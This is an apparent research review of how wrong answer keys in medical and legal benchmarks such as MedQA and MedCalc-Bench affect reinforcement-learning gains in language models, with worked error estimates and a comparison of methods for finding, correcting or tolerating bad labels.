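The advantage averaged 0.93 points across MedQA and the two later versions, with an interval of 0.4 to 1.5. That interval applies only to these two trained models, and the advantage could easily be a point higher or lower for a second pair trained the same way.

### Better than its labels

The original labels matched the physicians on 20% of the disputed questions, so a model that had learned to reproduce those labels perfectly would have scored 20%. The model trained on the original labels scored 38.4%, about 10 points more than before training.

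The correct labels probably outweighed many of the wrong ones. Much of the task is recalling formulas. When Krohn-Grimberghe gave GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, the rule for each calculator, its accuracy rose from 51.9% to 81.5% without any training. A model that learns a formula from correctly labelled patients can apply it to a patient whose label is based on a misread value. Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect in mathematics.

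Part of the improvement may have been unrelated to medicine. Ye and colleagues cut off responses at 1,600 tokens, so both models could have improved by learning to finish within that limit and give a readable answer. This would help explain the rise from 28%, but not the difference between the two models.

### Errors in other machine-made answers

A second medical dataset, whose answers came from a simpler program, had a similar share of wrong answers. Stinard (2026) wrote 400 questions for *ClinicalBench* about the hospital records of 43 patients, such as whether a disease is current or past. A text-processing system with a rule-based classifier produced the reference answers, and physicians corrected 54 of them.

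Stinard, an emergency physician, then reviewed about 120 of the questions, most of them twice, giving 241 ratings. Stinard judged the reference answer fully correct in only 44% of the ratings and defective in some way in the other 56%, including 29.5% where it was outright wrong and 19.5% where it needed revision. Two outside physicians, who rated a smaller set, judged 61 to 64% of the answers defective.

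The review sampled some types of question much more heavily than others, but this made little difference to the defect rate, which is about 54% when each type is weighted by its share of the 400 questions. That estimate is uncertain because it relies on only ten ratings for questions about negation, which make up more than a quarter of the set.

As in MedCalc-Bench, one faulty rule could produce many wrong answers. The classifier took "history of" a disease to mean the disease was over, but doctors also use the phrase for chronic conditions such as heart failure. On questions about medication changes, the system confused drugs ordered during a hospital stay with those prescribed at discharge, and none of its answers to these questions was fully correct.

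Both sets have far more wrong answers than the 2.9% that panels of doctors found in MedQA, whose keys come from human-written exams. This doesn't prove that machines label worse than people, because reading a long hospital record is harder than answering a short exam question, and a physician working alone would make mistakes too. The estimate of about 12% for the Portuguese law questions that GPT-4o rewrote also suggests that error rates vary widely with the task and method.

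### What the result implies for exam questions

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment or run the same comparison on medical exam questions. The closest available estimate comes from scaling down the MedCalc-Bench result.

Of the 887 test questions with recomputed labels, 286 (32%) had a new label that differed from the original. The training questions passed through the same filter, so roughly a third of their original labels were probably wrong too. If training with a third of the labels wrong lowers the score by 4 to 9 points, and the loss is proportional to the share of wrong labels, then 3% wrong labels would lower it by about 0.4 to 0.8 points and 10% by about 1.3 to 2.8. These figures are near the low end of the range that the mathematics experiments suggested.

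The assumption that the loss is proportional to the share of wrong labels is a guess. Zhu and Kang saw no threshold below which wrong labels were harmless in mathematics, but that doesn't show how steeply the loss falls at 3%. Wrong exam keys would also be active more often than many of the wrong labels here, because exams offer only a few options. However, fewer of them would come from a single faulty rule.

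Developers still train on MedCalc-Bench. In *MedCalc-R1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO on 9,765 of its training questions, and Krohn-Grimberghe lists their work as using the original version. Their reward gives extra credit the closer an answer is to the label, so a label can affect training even if no response matches it, because the responses nearest to it score highest. Other studies have switched to the revised data. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026), for example, cites the audits as its reason for testing on the corrected release.

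## Are the reported gains larger than the error in the keys?

Most reported gains on MedQA are larger than the error in its keys. If 2.9% of the test keys are wrong, a model that learned to match all the wrong keys would gain at most 2.9 percentage points. Developers report gains from reinforcement learning of up to 17.5 points, although the 17.5-point gain depends heavily on how the researchers measured the model's starting score. Some gains are smaller than 2.9 points, and the science and law tests have no audited key error rate to compare with.

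### What reinforcement learning added

Many developers first train the model to imitate worked answers, which is called supervised training, and only then reward it for matching the keys. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained two Llama models this way in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* and published scores for both stages. Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (2026) did the same in *MedPsy* for two small medical models designed for phones and laptops. Liu and colleagues skipped the supervised stage, so they attribute their whole gain to reinforcement learning.

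In law, *Unilaw-R1* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on Chinese judicial exam questions and tested it on 800 others. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used 3,462 real Chinese cases, with reference answers from court documents rather than an exam key.

The table shows scores in percent. The last column but one gives the rise from the score just before reinforcement learning.

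| Study and model size | Test (questions) | Base | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning | Gain from reinforcement learning | Audited key error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 8B | MedQA (1,273) | 58.7 | none | 76.2 | 17.5 | 2.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, 70B | MedQA (1,273) | 78.4 | none | 87.5 | 9.1 | 2.9% |
| Chen and colleagues, 8B | MedQA (1,273) | 58.7 | 69.0 | 72.6 | 3.6 | 2.9% |
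| Chen and colleagues, 70B | MedQA (1,273) | 78.4 | 80.3 | 83.3 | 3.0 | 2.9% |
| Vitabile and colleagues, 1.7B | MedQA (1,273) | 47.2 | 68.8 | 75.1 | 6.3 | 2.9% |
| Vitabile and colleagues, 4B | MedQA (1,273) | 70.9 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 0.1 | 2.9% |
| Chen and colleagues, 8B | GPQA, genetics and molecular biology (about 78) | 44.1 | 51.0 | 57.5 | 6.5 | None |
| Cai and colleagues, 7B | Chinese judicial exam (800) | 29.9 | 33.3 | 35.6 | 2.3 | None |
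| Hu and colleagues, 8B | Chinese court cases (3,462) | 64.1 | 76.7 | 77.9 | 1.2 | None |

When training included a supervised stage, that stage usually produced most of the gain. Chen and colleagues' 8B model improved by 13.9 points on MedQA, but only 3.6 came from reinforcement learning. Vitabile and colleagues' 4B model improved by 13.5 points, and reinforcement learning contributed the equivalent of one question.

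The size of the gain also depends on the model's earlier training. Chen and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to three versions of their 8B model. Reinforcement learning added 1.2 points on MedQA after supervised training on answers without reasoning, 2.1 after training on short reasoning and 3.6 after training on long reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods by training a model with each on the same MedQA keys. The two models scored about the same on MedQA. On 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored about 8 points higher, possibly because the other had learned to give a letter without reasoning.

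Even when reinforcement learning raises a model's score, the answer key may contribute little to the gain. *FaithMed* (2026) compares a reward for the final answer alone with one that also scores the reasoning steps. A 4B model started at 70.6% on MedQA and reached 71.3% with the answer reward alone and 74.8% with the reward that also scored the steps.

### How low was the starting score?

Liu and colleagues report a 17.5-point gain for Llama 3.1 8B, from 58.7% to 76.2%. In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen models on MedQA, apparently including the same one, and all fourteen scored at least 67.5%. From a starting score of 67.5% or higher, the gain would be at most 8.7 points. But the trained model might also have scored higher under the later test's conditions, so the true gain could be between 8.7 and 17.5 points.

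Prompting is one likely reason for the difference. Liu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B scored 61.5% on MedQA with an ordinary prompt and 64.5% when prompted to reason step by step. On the GPQA questions, the same change raised its score from 42.6% to 52.6%. They report scores for the untrained Llama models only with the ordinary prompt.

A model can also gain many points without learning any medicine, by learning to reason before answering and to put the letter where the grading program looks for it. *Medmarks* found that a grading program sometimes marked correct answers wrong because the model had ignored the formatting instructions, and that small models ignored them more often. When Liu and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to put its answers to MedQA's training questions in a box, it matched the key in only about 41% of its attempts.

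Their smaller experiments support this explanation. Training on only 1,200 questions raised the MedQA score by 15.5 points, almost as much as the full set of 19,178. Another run used 2,400 questions that the untrained model already answered correctly at least four times out of five, and the resulting model matched or beat Chen and colleagues' 8B model on several tests. So few questions, and such easy ones, could hardly have taught the model many of MedQA's mistakes.

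### Why most key errors cancel out

A 4-point gain on a test can be meaningful even if 7% of the keys are wrong, because the model is scored on the same questions with the same keys before and after training. If a wrong key lowers both scores by a point, the difference between them doesn't change.

Let e be the key error rate, a the model's accuracy on questions with correct keys, and m the share of wrong keys that its answers match. Its score is then:

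score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

Writing Δ for the change during training, the gain is:

gain = (1 − e) × Δa + e × Δm

Real improvement contributes (1 − e) × Δa to the reported gain, and agreeing with wrong keys contributes e × Δm. The table shows both parts for two imaginary models, with e = 0.07. That is much higher than MedQA's key error rate but close to its share of defective questions, so the calculation roughly treats every defective question as having a wrong key.

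| | Learns only medicine | Also learns the key's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in accuracy on correctly keyed questions (Δa) | 5 points | 3 points |
| Rise in the share of wrong keys matched (Δm) | 0 points | 30 points |
| Gain from correctly keyed questions | 0.93 × 5 = 4.65 | 0.93 × 3 = 2.79 |
| Gain from wrong keys | 0 | 0.07 × 30 = 2.10 |
| Reported gain | 4.65 | 4.89 |

The model that learned the key's mistakes has the higher reported gain, although it improved less at medicine. More than half of its gain is still real. With 7% of the keys wrong, a 4-point gain would be entirely false only if the share of wrong keys the model matched rose by 57 percentage points (4/0.07) and it did not improve on the other questions.

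MedQA's key error rate is 2.9%, so a model that went from matching none of the wrong keys to matching all of them would gain only 2.9 points. At least 1.1 points of a 4-point gain would therefore have to come from real improvement on the correctly keyed questions.

A more realistic rise in m would add less than a point. Med-Gemini matched at least about 57% of the MedQA keys that Saab and colleagues' panels of doctors rejected. Suppose a model matches 25% of them before reinforcement learning, as it would by guessing, and 57% afterwards. This would raise its score by 0.029 × 32, or about 0.9 points. If this happened to Chen and colleagues' 8B model, which gained 3.6 points, its accuracy on the correctly keyed questions rose by about 2.8 points.

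Key errors can also hide progress. A model that learns more medicine may stop making a mistake that the key contains, and its correct answer is then marked wrong. If the model that learned only medicine had also matched the wrong keys 30 percentage points less often, its reported gain would have been 4.65 − 2.10 = 2.55 percentage points.

MedCalc-Bench is very different, because at least 27% of its original labels appear to be faulty. The 4B model in *FaithMed* rose from 29.6% to 39.0% on this test when trained with a reward for the final answer alone. If the test used the original labels, a 35-point rise in the share of faulty labels the model matched could account for the whole gain.

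### When a model can learn the test's mistakes

The greatest risk comes from training and testing on questions from the same source. Liu, Chen, Zhang, Vitabile and their colleagues all trained on questions from MedQA's training split and tested on its test split. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a similar design, using 12,000 training questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA that don't overlap with the test questions.

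Developers often check for such overlap. Chen and colleagues removed any training question that shared 64 consecutive characters with a test question. Vitabile and colleagues found that 157 test questions (1.1%) overlapped with training data, and leaving them out did not change the models' ranking. These checks make it harder for a model to memorise the test, but they can't detect two differently worded questions whose keys rely on the same outdated guideline.

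Only mistakes that recur in both sets, such as answers based on a common misconception or a repealed law, carry over in this way, so isolated typing errors do not.

Cai and colleagues' law model is particularly exposed to this problem. Most of its training questions came from *JEC-QA*, which predates China's Civil Code of 2021. Its test questions came from the national judicial exams of 2015 to 2021, most of which also predate the Code. A model that learned the old rules would score well on both, even where the law has since changed. Some test questions from before 2019 might also appear in *JEC-QA*, although the model probably hadn't memorised many, since its final score was 35.6%.

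The supervised stage can teach wrong keys too. Cai and colleagues generated reasoning with DeepSeek-R1 and kept it if the answer matched the key. For a tenth of the responses that didn't match, they asked another model to write an explanation for the recorded answer. A later filter scored the quality of the reasoning, but a persuasive defence of a wrong key could have passed. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o revise its reasoning until it reached the recorded answer, and dropped the question if it never did. In both cases, the model could have learned to match more of the wrong keys before reinforcement learning began, and the gain from reinforcement learning alone would not include that increase.

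As with Humanity's Last Exam, concentrating on questions a model gets wrong can raise the share of wrong keys. Vitabile and colleagues split reinforcement learning into two stages. For the second, they kept every question the model had missed in all five attempts and added half as many that it had answered correctly.

For their 1.7B model, the entire gain from reinforcement learning on MedQA came in the second stage. The score fell from 68.8% to 68.2% in the first stage, then rose to 75.1%. Other results point to real improvement, although a model that had learned the key's mistakes might show the same pattern on MedQA. The score on MedXpertQA, a separate and much harder medical test, also rose in the second stage, from 16.3% to 21.3%. When Vitabile and colleagues replaced the selected questions with the same number of random ones, scores on the easier tests hardly changed. If those tests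 include MedQA, as seems likely, the missed questions did not cause the rise.

Tests from other sources give similar evidence. Liu and colleagues' 8B model gained 7.9 points on medical questions from MMLU-Pro and 9.1 on MedXpertQA, without training on either. The wrong keys in those tests are less likely to match the mistakes in MedQA's training questions.

A model may also have seen the test, because these questions are public. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models succeeded about a quarter of the time, though they may have inferred some questions from distinctive options. Their accuracy held up on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, so memory probably doesn't explain most of their scores. If a model saw the test before reinforcement learning, memory would already have raised its starting score, and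 would affect the gain only if the model came to rely on it more or less.

### Rescoring the answers

A developer who has saved the model's answers from before and after training can measure both parts of the gain:

1. Have experts audit the test and separate the questions with wrong keys from those with correct ones.
2. Compare the two sets of answers on the correctly keyed questions. The difference is Δa.
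3. Count how many wrong keys the model matched before and after. The difference is Δm.
4. Mark the answers to the wrongly keyed questions again with corrected keys, to see whether the model moved away from the right answers.

In the example with e = 0.07, leaving out the wrongly keyed questions would change the two models' gains from 4.65 and 4.89 points to 5 and 3, which puts the models in the right order. If the answers were instead marked with corrected keys, and the second model had originally answered correctly every question on which it later learned the key's mistake, its gain would fall to 2.79 − 2.10, or about 0.7 points.

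None of the studies in the table of gains appears to have published this comparison. Ye and colleagues came closest on MedCalc-Bench, where they marked their trained models against physicians' answers. But they did not report how often the model trained on the original labels matched the wrong labels before and after training, so it is unknown how much of its gain on the original test came from matching them.

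They also marked the same answers from four leading models against both sets of labels. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the original labels, and 16 to 23 points higher on the corrected ones. This difference is far larger than most of the reinforcement learning gains in the table, but it shows how much the labels changed the models' scores, not how much any model improved.

For MedQA, Saab and colleagues and Nananukul and Kejriwal rescored only finished models, not one model before and after training.

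Rescoring would be fairly precise even though MedQA has only about 37 wrong keys. If the model's result changed on 15 of those questions, the 95% margin on Δm would be about 20 points. But Δm counts for only 2.9% of the score, so the resulting uncertainty in the gain would be about 0.6 points.

### Could the gain be chance?

Sampling error is a separate problem from bad keys. It arises because a different set of questions of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. For a model that scores 80% on MedQA's 1,273 questions, the 95% margin is:

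1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,273) ≈ 2.2 points

The margin of error for a difference between two scores is larger if the models answered different questions. In that case, the margin for the rise from 69.0% to 72.6% in Chen and colleagues' 8B model would be about 3.5 points, so the 3.6-point gain would only just be distinguishable from chance.

Both versions of the model answered the same questions, however, so a paired comparison is possible. Questions that both versions got right, or both got wrong, don't contribute to the difference. If b answers changed from wrong to right and c from right to wrong, out of n questions, the margin is:

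1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

A gain of 3.6 points is about 46 questions. Chen and colleagues do not report how many answers improved and how many got worse. If, for illustration, 98 improved and 52 got worse, the margin would be about 1.9 points, well below the gain.

The law result is less certain. Cai and colleagues' gain of 2.3 points amounts to 18 of their 800 questions. If 59 answers improved and 41 got worse, the margin of error would be about 2.4 points, so chance alone could explain the gain. But they also found gains of 2 points on each of two broader collections of Chinese legal tasks, one with 14,150 entries, which makes a real improvement more likely.

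The GPQA percentages that Chen and colleagues report are consistent with a set of only 78 questions, 16 in genetics and 62 in molecular biology. On a set that size, their 6.5-point gain is about five questions, which could easily be luck. They averaged five attempts at the test, which reduces the randomness in the model's answers but doesn't make up for the small number of questions. Liu and colleagues' 70B model gained 21.7 points, or about 17 questions, on what appears to be the same set, which would be hard to explain by chance.

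Training also varies from run to run. A different random seed changes details such as the order of the questions and the responses sampled, which produces a slightly different model. None of the studies in the table of gains appears to report repeated runs of its main training. Vitabile and colleagues averaged three evaluations of each model, but that doesn't show how much the results would change with a second training run. A gain of one or two points from a single run is therefore weak evidence for a training method, even on a test with no errors in its key.

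A larger test reduces sampling error, and repeated training runs reduce the uncertainty from random seeds, but neither reduces the bias from wrong keys. If a test had ten times as many questions and the same key error rate, a model that learned the key's mistakes would gain just as many percentage points from them.

### Errors matter most near the top

A model that always gives the correct answer never matches a wrong key, so m is 0 and its score is 1 − e. That score would be 97.1% on MedQA. The best model in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test scored 94.7%, only 2.4 points lower.

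As scores approach this ceiling, wrong keys can account for a growing share of a model's apparent mistakes. The last column of the table gives the largest possible share, which occurs if the model matches none of the 37 wrong keys.

| MedQA score | Answers that differ from the key | Largest share due to wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 58.7% (Llama 3.1 8B, untrained) | 526 | 7% |
| 76.2% (Liu and colleagues' 8B model) | 303 | 12% |
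| 87.5% (Liu and colleagues' 70B model) | 159 | 23% |
| 94.7% (best model in September 2026) | 67 | 55% |

A model can score above 97.1% only by giving some answers that the doctors' panels considered wrong. To score 99%, it would have to match about two-thirds of the keys the panels rejected, even if it answered every other question correctly. Such a score would suggest that the model had learned the exam's mistakes, or that the doctors had rejected some correct keys.

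When scores are near the ceiling and gains are small, the weaker model can therefore show the larger gain. Suppose two models each start with 95% accuracy on the correctly keyed questions and match 60% of the wrong keys. The first improves to 98% on the correctly keyed questions and matches 40% of the wrong keys, so its score rises by 2.3 points. The second improves to 97% but matches 80% of the wrong keys, so its score rises by 2.5 points.

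## How can wrong keys be found, corrected or made harmless?

The best-supported remedy is to have strong models flag suspect keys before training and have experts check them. Two other approaches leave the wrong keys in the dataset and try to limit their effect during training. One replaces keys with the model's own answers. This has recovered several points of accuracy in mathematics, but it cannot correct a mistake that the model shares. The other adjusts the rewards for an estimated error rate, which does little against a key that is wrong in the same way every time the question is used.

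### Confident learning

Confident learning finds wrong labels by comparing them with a classifier's predictions:

1. Train a classifier on part of the data and let it predict the rest. Repeat this until every example has a prediction from a classifier that did not train on it.
2. For each class, average the probability that the classifier gives to that class on the examples labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
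3. Flag any example whose probability for a different class exceeds that class's threshold.
4. Ask people to check the flagged examples.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. The true rate could be higher because the method misses some errors. Removing or correcting the errors did not change how models ranked.

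The method suits labels such as "cat" and "dog", which mean the same thing throughout a dataset. In an exam, option B is a different answer in every question, so an average probability for B is meaningless. A model used to check an exam key therefore has to be able to answer questions on the subject.

### Asking a model to judge the key

Gema and colleagues used their hand-checked MMLU questions to test whether models could find the defective ones. They asked four models from early 2024 to mark each question "ok" or "not ok". In some runs, they added two examples of each type of error, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or supplied five passages from Wikipedia or a collection of web text.

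The table shows results for Claude 3 Opus, the best of the four models. Recall is the share of defective questions that the model flagged. Precision is the share of its flags that were right. Gema and colleagues do not list precision, so its ranges are calculated from recall and two combined scores. The ranges are rough because the published scores appear to be averages over subjects.

| Method | Recall | Approximate precision |
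|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 27% | 27–30% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 45% | 24–28% |
| Reasoning and examples | 49% | 16–24% |
| Wikipedia passages | 83% | 14–17% |

With the passages, the model found most of the defective questions, but only about one in six of its flags was right. With the simple question, Llama 3 70B found just 10% of the defective questions. Gema and colleagues concluded that automatic detection was not good enough to produce a high-quality dataset. Current models are much stronger and would probably do better, but even a good detector produces many false flags when most keys are right.

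### Why experts need to check the flags

Suppose 5% of the keys in a set of 1,000 questions are wrong. A detector catches 80% of the wrong keys and also flags 5% of the sound ones. It flags 40 of the 50 wrong keys and about 47 or 48 of the 950 sound ones, so about 46% of its flags are right:

precision = (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 46%

The same detector's precision depends heavily on the error rate.

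| Share of wrong keys | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 14% |
| 2.9% (MedQA) | 32% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 18% (close to Humanity's Last Exam) | 78% |

Dropping every flagged question would still reduce the share of wrong keys. In the example that starts with 5% wrong, 10 wrong keys would remain among about 912 questions, or 1.1%. But the developer would also lose about 5% of the sound questions, and these probably wouldn't be a random sample.

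Requiring agreement among several strong models can reduce false flags. A second reviewer can also help, as in Nananukul and Kejriwal's audit. Experts can then review only the questions that are still flagged, as physicians did in Ye and colleagues' work on MedCalc-Bench.

Searching for questions where models disagree with the key will miss any mistake that the models share with it. If the doctors' panels were right about MedQA, a search based on Med-Gemini's disagreements with the key would have missed more than half of the wrong keys. To estimate how many errors the search missed, a developer needs experts to check a random sample of unflagged questions too.

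### What developers report doing

Several recent training reports describe automatic filters, mostly for mathematics. For its reasoning model *Magistral* (2025), Mistral sampled several answers to each problem and dropped the problem if most of the answers agreed with each other but not with the key. It filtered in two stages, the second with a stronger model, because the first model would have rejected many hard problems as unsolvable.

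They also rewrote multiple-choice problems without the options. This should make some wrong keys inactive, because a policy can no longer match them by guessing among four letters. In medicine, though, this would replace some key errors with checker errors.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes how developers compared a weak model with a strong one. They discarded questions that the strong model always failed, because many were ambiguous or had wrong keys. They also found wrong keys among questions where the weak model's answers consistently matched the key, and suspected that it had memorised the flawed answers.

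One filter for science questions kept a question only if a strong model's success rate was at least 50 percentage points higher than a weak model's. If the key is wrong and the strong model knows the right answer, its success rate as scored by the key is near zero, so the filter removes the question. A wrong key survives only if the strong model reproduces the mistake much more often than the weak one. The filter also removes many sound questions, including easy ones that both models answer correctly.

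Other filters catch only some kinds of wrong key. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes dropping problems with 0% or 100% accuracy after each pass, then bringing back a random 10% of the hard ones and 1% of the easy ones. This removes most wrong keys that give every attempt the same reward, but leaves those that produce mixed rewards.

*MiroMind-M1* (2025) reports removing problems whose answers have several valid interpretations, because these problems destabilised training. *Vero* (2026), a recipe for visual reasoning, reports removing questions with missing keys, impossible values or answers of the wrong type, such as "Italy" for a question about a person. Such rules would have caught an albumin level of 17.1 if someone had set a valid range, but they cannot detect a key that gives drug B when drug C is better.

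### When the models are wrong and the key is right

Removing questions because models disagree with the key also removes questions where the key is right and the models share an error. If Nananukul and Kejriwal had dropped all 94 questions where most models agreed on an answer other than the key, they would have lost 35 whose keys passed their audit. Training on those 35 could have corrected mistakes that the models share.

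*OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that transcribes page images, gives a more extreme example. The developers sampled each page eight times and set aside 6,096 pages on which the samples agreed. The model had transcribed 4,713 of them correctly and was uniformly poor on 1,215. The agreement pointed to a suspect reference on only 168, or 12% of the 1,383 pages that the model had not transcribed correctly. Training without the 6,096 pages gave mixed results, so the developers used the full corpus.

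The proportion could be very different for medical exam questions than for transcription. But a developer who filters the training and test sets the same way would not notice the loss, because the test would no longer contain the questions that expose the models' shared errors.

### Replacing keys during training

Yang and colleagues' method, Online Label Refinement (OLR), uses changes in the model's answers to decide which keys to replace:

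1. For the first few passes through the data, training uses the original keys. On each pass, the program records the most common answer to each question and the share of rollouts that gave it.
2. The program fits a straight line to those shares. The slope has to be above a threshold, so the rollouts must be converging on one answer.
3. The current majority answer must also be the one that has been the majority most often so far.
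4. If both conditions hold, the majority answer replaces the key when the program calculates the reward. Otherwise the original key stays in use.

Suppose the correct answer is C but the key is B, and the share of rollouts that answer C over five passes is 3/8, 4/8, 4/8, 6/8 and 6/8. That share rises with a slope of 0.10 per pass. Yang and colleagues got their best mathematics results when they waited five passes and used a slope threshold of 0.05, so under those settings C would replace B as the key.

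The table shows how many points OLR added to accuracy in the experiments described earlier, compared with ordinary GRPO on the same wrong labels.

| Share of wrong labels | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | GPQA Diamond, inactive | GPQA Diamond, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.4 | +5.8 | +0.5 | +5.1 |
| 30% | +5.7 | +1.7 | +6.6 | +8.0 |
| 50% | +8.8 | +6.4 | +9.6 | +3.6 |
| 70% | +2.1 | +2.2 | +3.5 | +7.1 |
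| 90% | +1.2 | +3.4 | +3.0 | +3.6 |

Every gain is positive, which is good evidence that the method helps in this setting. The sizes of the gains follow no clear pattern, so chance probably accounts for a few points in individual cells. When half the labels were wrong and the training set had 4,000 problems instead of 800, the gain in mathematics was 3.6 points for active labels and 5.6 for inactive ones.

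In the run with 50% active wrong labels, the majority answer was right for more than 90% of the questions OLR selected. Removing either condition reduced this accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Ignoring the labels and training only on majority answers scored 36.9% in mathematics, compared with 41.9% for OLR. An older method, which keeps the examples with the lowest training loss, scored only 18.1%. In RLVR, a low loss often means that every rollout got the same reward, so it is weak evidence of whether the key is correct.

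OLR's conditions suit a model that is still learning. If a strong model chooses C in seven of eight rollouts on every pass, the slope is zero and OLR leaves the wrong key in place, even though the eighth rollout may keep earning a reward for B. Medical runs that use each question only once or three times would also end before the five-pass wait does.

### When the model is confidently wrong

OLR checks whether the majority answer is becoming more common and staying the same, but a wrong answer can meet both conditions. If the key contains a misconception that the model has also learned, the majority answer matches the key and OLR leaves the error in place. If the key is right but the model increasingly gives the same wrong answer, OLR can replace the correct key with that answer.

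*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) shows how stable such errors can be. The researchers chose 32 problems on which a model's majority answer was almost always wrong, then trained the model to match its own majority answers. At a few early steps, one or two of the majority answers were correct. After 100 steps none were, though the model's answers had become more consistent. Its scores on two other mathematics tests still rose.

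This setup is harsher than OLR's, which starts with the original keys. If those keys were right, the first few passes would train the model away from the error. But the experiment shows that growing agreement is not enough to identify a correct answer.

At 90% active wrong labels, OLR raised the mathematics score from 21.7% to 25.1%, about where the model had been before training. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *DE-Venus*, a later training framework, that OLR reduces the damage from extreme corruption but doesn't eliminate it. Their second version replaces a key only if the new answer passes absolute thresholds and beats the current key by a set margin. It lists each accepted change, and experts could review the list before the next round of training.

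Voting may also fail to correct outdated medical and legal keys. Yang and colleagues assume that the model can already produce the correct answer to every question. If it can produce only the answer under the old rule, voting won't produce the new one, and someone has to supply the current text.

### Correcting the reward statistically

El Mansouri and colleagues' noise-corrected GRPO leaves the keys alone and adjusts the rewards. It needs the false positive rate (FP) and the false negative rate (FN). The corrected reward is:

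(observed reward − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, a reward of 1 becomes 0.9/0.7, about 1.29, and a reward of 0 becomes −0.1/0.7, about −0.14. A correct response receives 1.29 80% of the time and −0.14 otherwise, for an average of 1. An incorrect response averages 0. On average, the formula therefore gives the same rewards as a perfect grader.

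GRPO would cancel this adjustment, because it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also estimate the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have had, and divide by that instead. In one test on school mathematics, correcting the rewards alone lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.8%, while using both corrections raised it to 79.1%.

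El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates by setting aside 20% of the questions, corrupting half of the correct answers, and counting how often a reward model misjudged them. The largest gain was 6.7 points, for a small Llama model trained with Dr. GRPO. These experiments used unreliable graders, and the method assumes that errors depend only on whether a response is correct. In practice, the researchers also used one pair of error rates for all questions.

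Neither assumption holds for a wrong exam key. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions with 30 wrong keys, the pooled false positive rate is 1.5% and the pooled false negative rate is 3%, so the formula turns every reward of 1 into about 1.03 and every 0 into about −0.02. If a question's key is wrongly B, a rollout that answers B still gets the highest reward. The correction could have the right sign only if the developer knew the error rates for that question, and a developer who knew those could fix the key instead.

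Zhu and Kang tested five changes to GRPO on mathematics problems with 50% wrong labels. One was a related correction, policy gradient with forward correction (PGFC). They gave it the true error rates, which a developer would normally have to estimate. The other four were Dr. GRPO, DAPO, a method that adjusts clipping, and a correction for differences between the sampling and training software.

None of the five methods beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on all the tests, and all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on correct labels. On the database tasks with human errors, models trained with PGFC scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected answers. Zhu and Kang did not test OLR, so their result does not contradict the gains reported for it. Most exams have far lower error rates than the data they used, so there is less damage to repair.

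### Larger and more varied batches

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) suggests that combining many questions in each update can also limit the harm from a wrong key. In batches of 64 or more questions, a question's own contribution made up less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The rest came from the other questions, so an isolated wrong key has little influence if the other keys are correct.

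They then reversed some of the rewards and scored how closely the resulting update matched the correct one. A score of 1 means that both point in the same direction. When they reversed 20% of the rewards at random, the score stayed at about 1. When they reversed 20% by a shared rule based on response length, it fell to 0.29, and at about 30% it was negative.

Large batches of varied questions should therefore protect a model better from scattered copying errors than from several keys that follow the same outdated guideline. Wilson and colleagues expect the protection to weaken when many questions share a misconception or when training repeats the same questions. It was incomplete even in their short runs. After 20 steps, the model's majority answer was right on 84.5% of MATH-500 when it trained on correct labels, but on only 77.2% when it trained on its own votes.

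### Dropping, correcting or accepting more answers

A developer could also leave the keys as they are. Rahman and colleagues replaced up to 30% of labels with the model's own common mistakes, and accuracy stayed close to that of clean training in most of the seven combinations of model and subject they tested. But Zhu and Kang found no safe level of wrong labels. A wrong drug recommendation can matter even if the average loss in accuracy is small, so the case for cleaning is stronger in medicine than a benchmark score suggests.

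The table shows the estimated work of finding and correcting wrong keys in MedQA's 10,178 training questions, based on 295 wrong keys and the detector from the earlier example, which would flag about 730 questions. A first review takes three doctors four minutes each, roughly the pace in Saab and colleagues' study. Finding a new answer takes two clinicians 29 minutes each, as in *FindTheFlaws*.

| Action | Expert time | Sound questions lost | Wrong keys missed by the detector |
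|---|---|---|---|
| Drop everything flagged | None | About 490 | About 59 |
| Review the flags and drop the bad questions | About 150 hours | Few | About 59 |
| Review the flags and correct the bad keys | About 375 hours | Few | About 59 |
| Review all 10,178 questions | About 2,000 hours | Few | Not applicable |

Correcting the keys would save about 236 questions, only 2.3% of the set, and take more than twice as much expert time as dropping those questions. For most training sets, dropping questions with wrong keys after review therefore seems better. Correction is worth the extra time when a key is outdated, because the model may well have learned the old rule and needs training on the new one. Correction also takes little time when a copying error has damaged the question and the source is available.

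New keys can be wrong too, as some of Ye and colleagues' recomputed labels probably were. Two experts working independently would catch some of these errors, and a developer can drop the questions the experts still disagree on.

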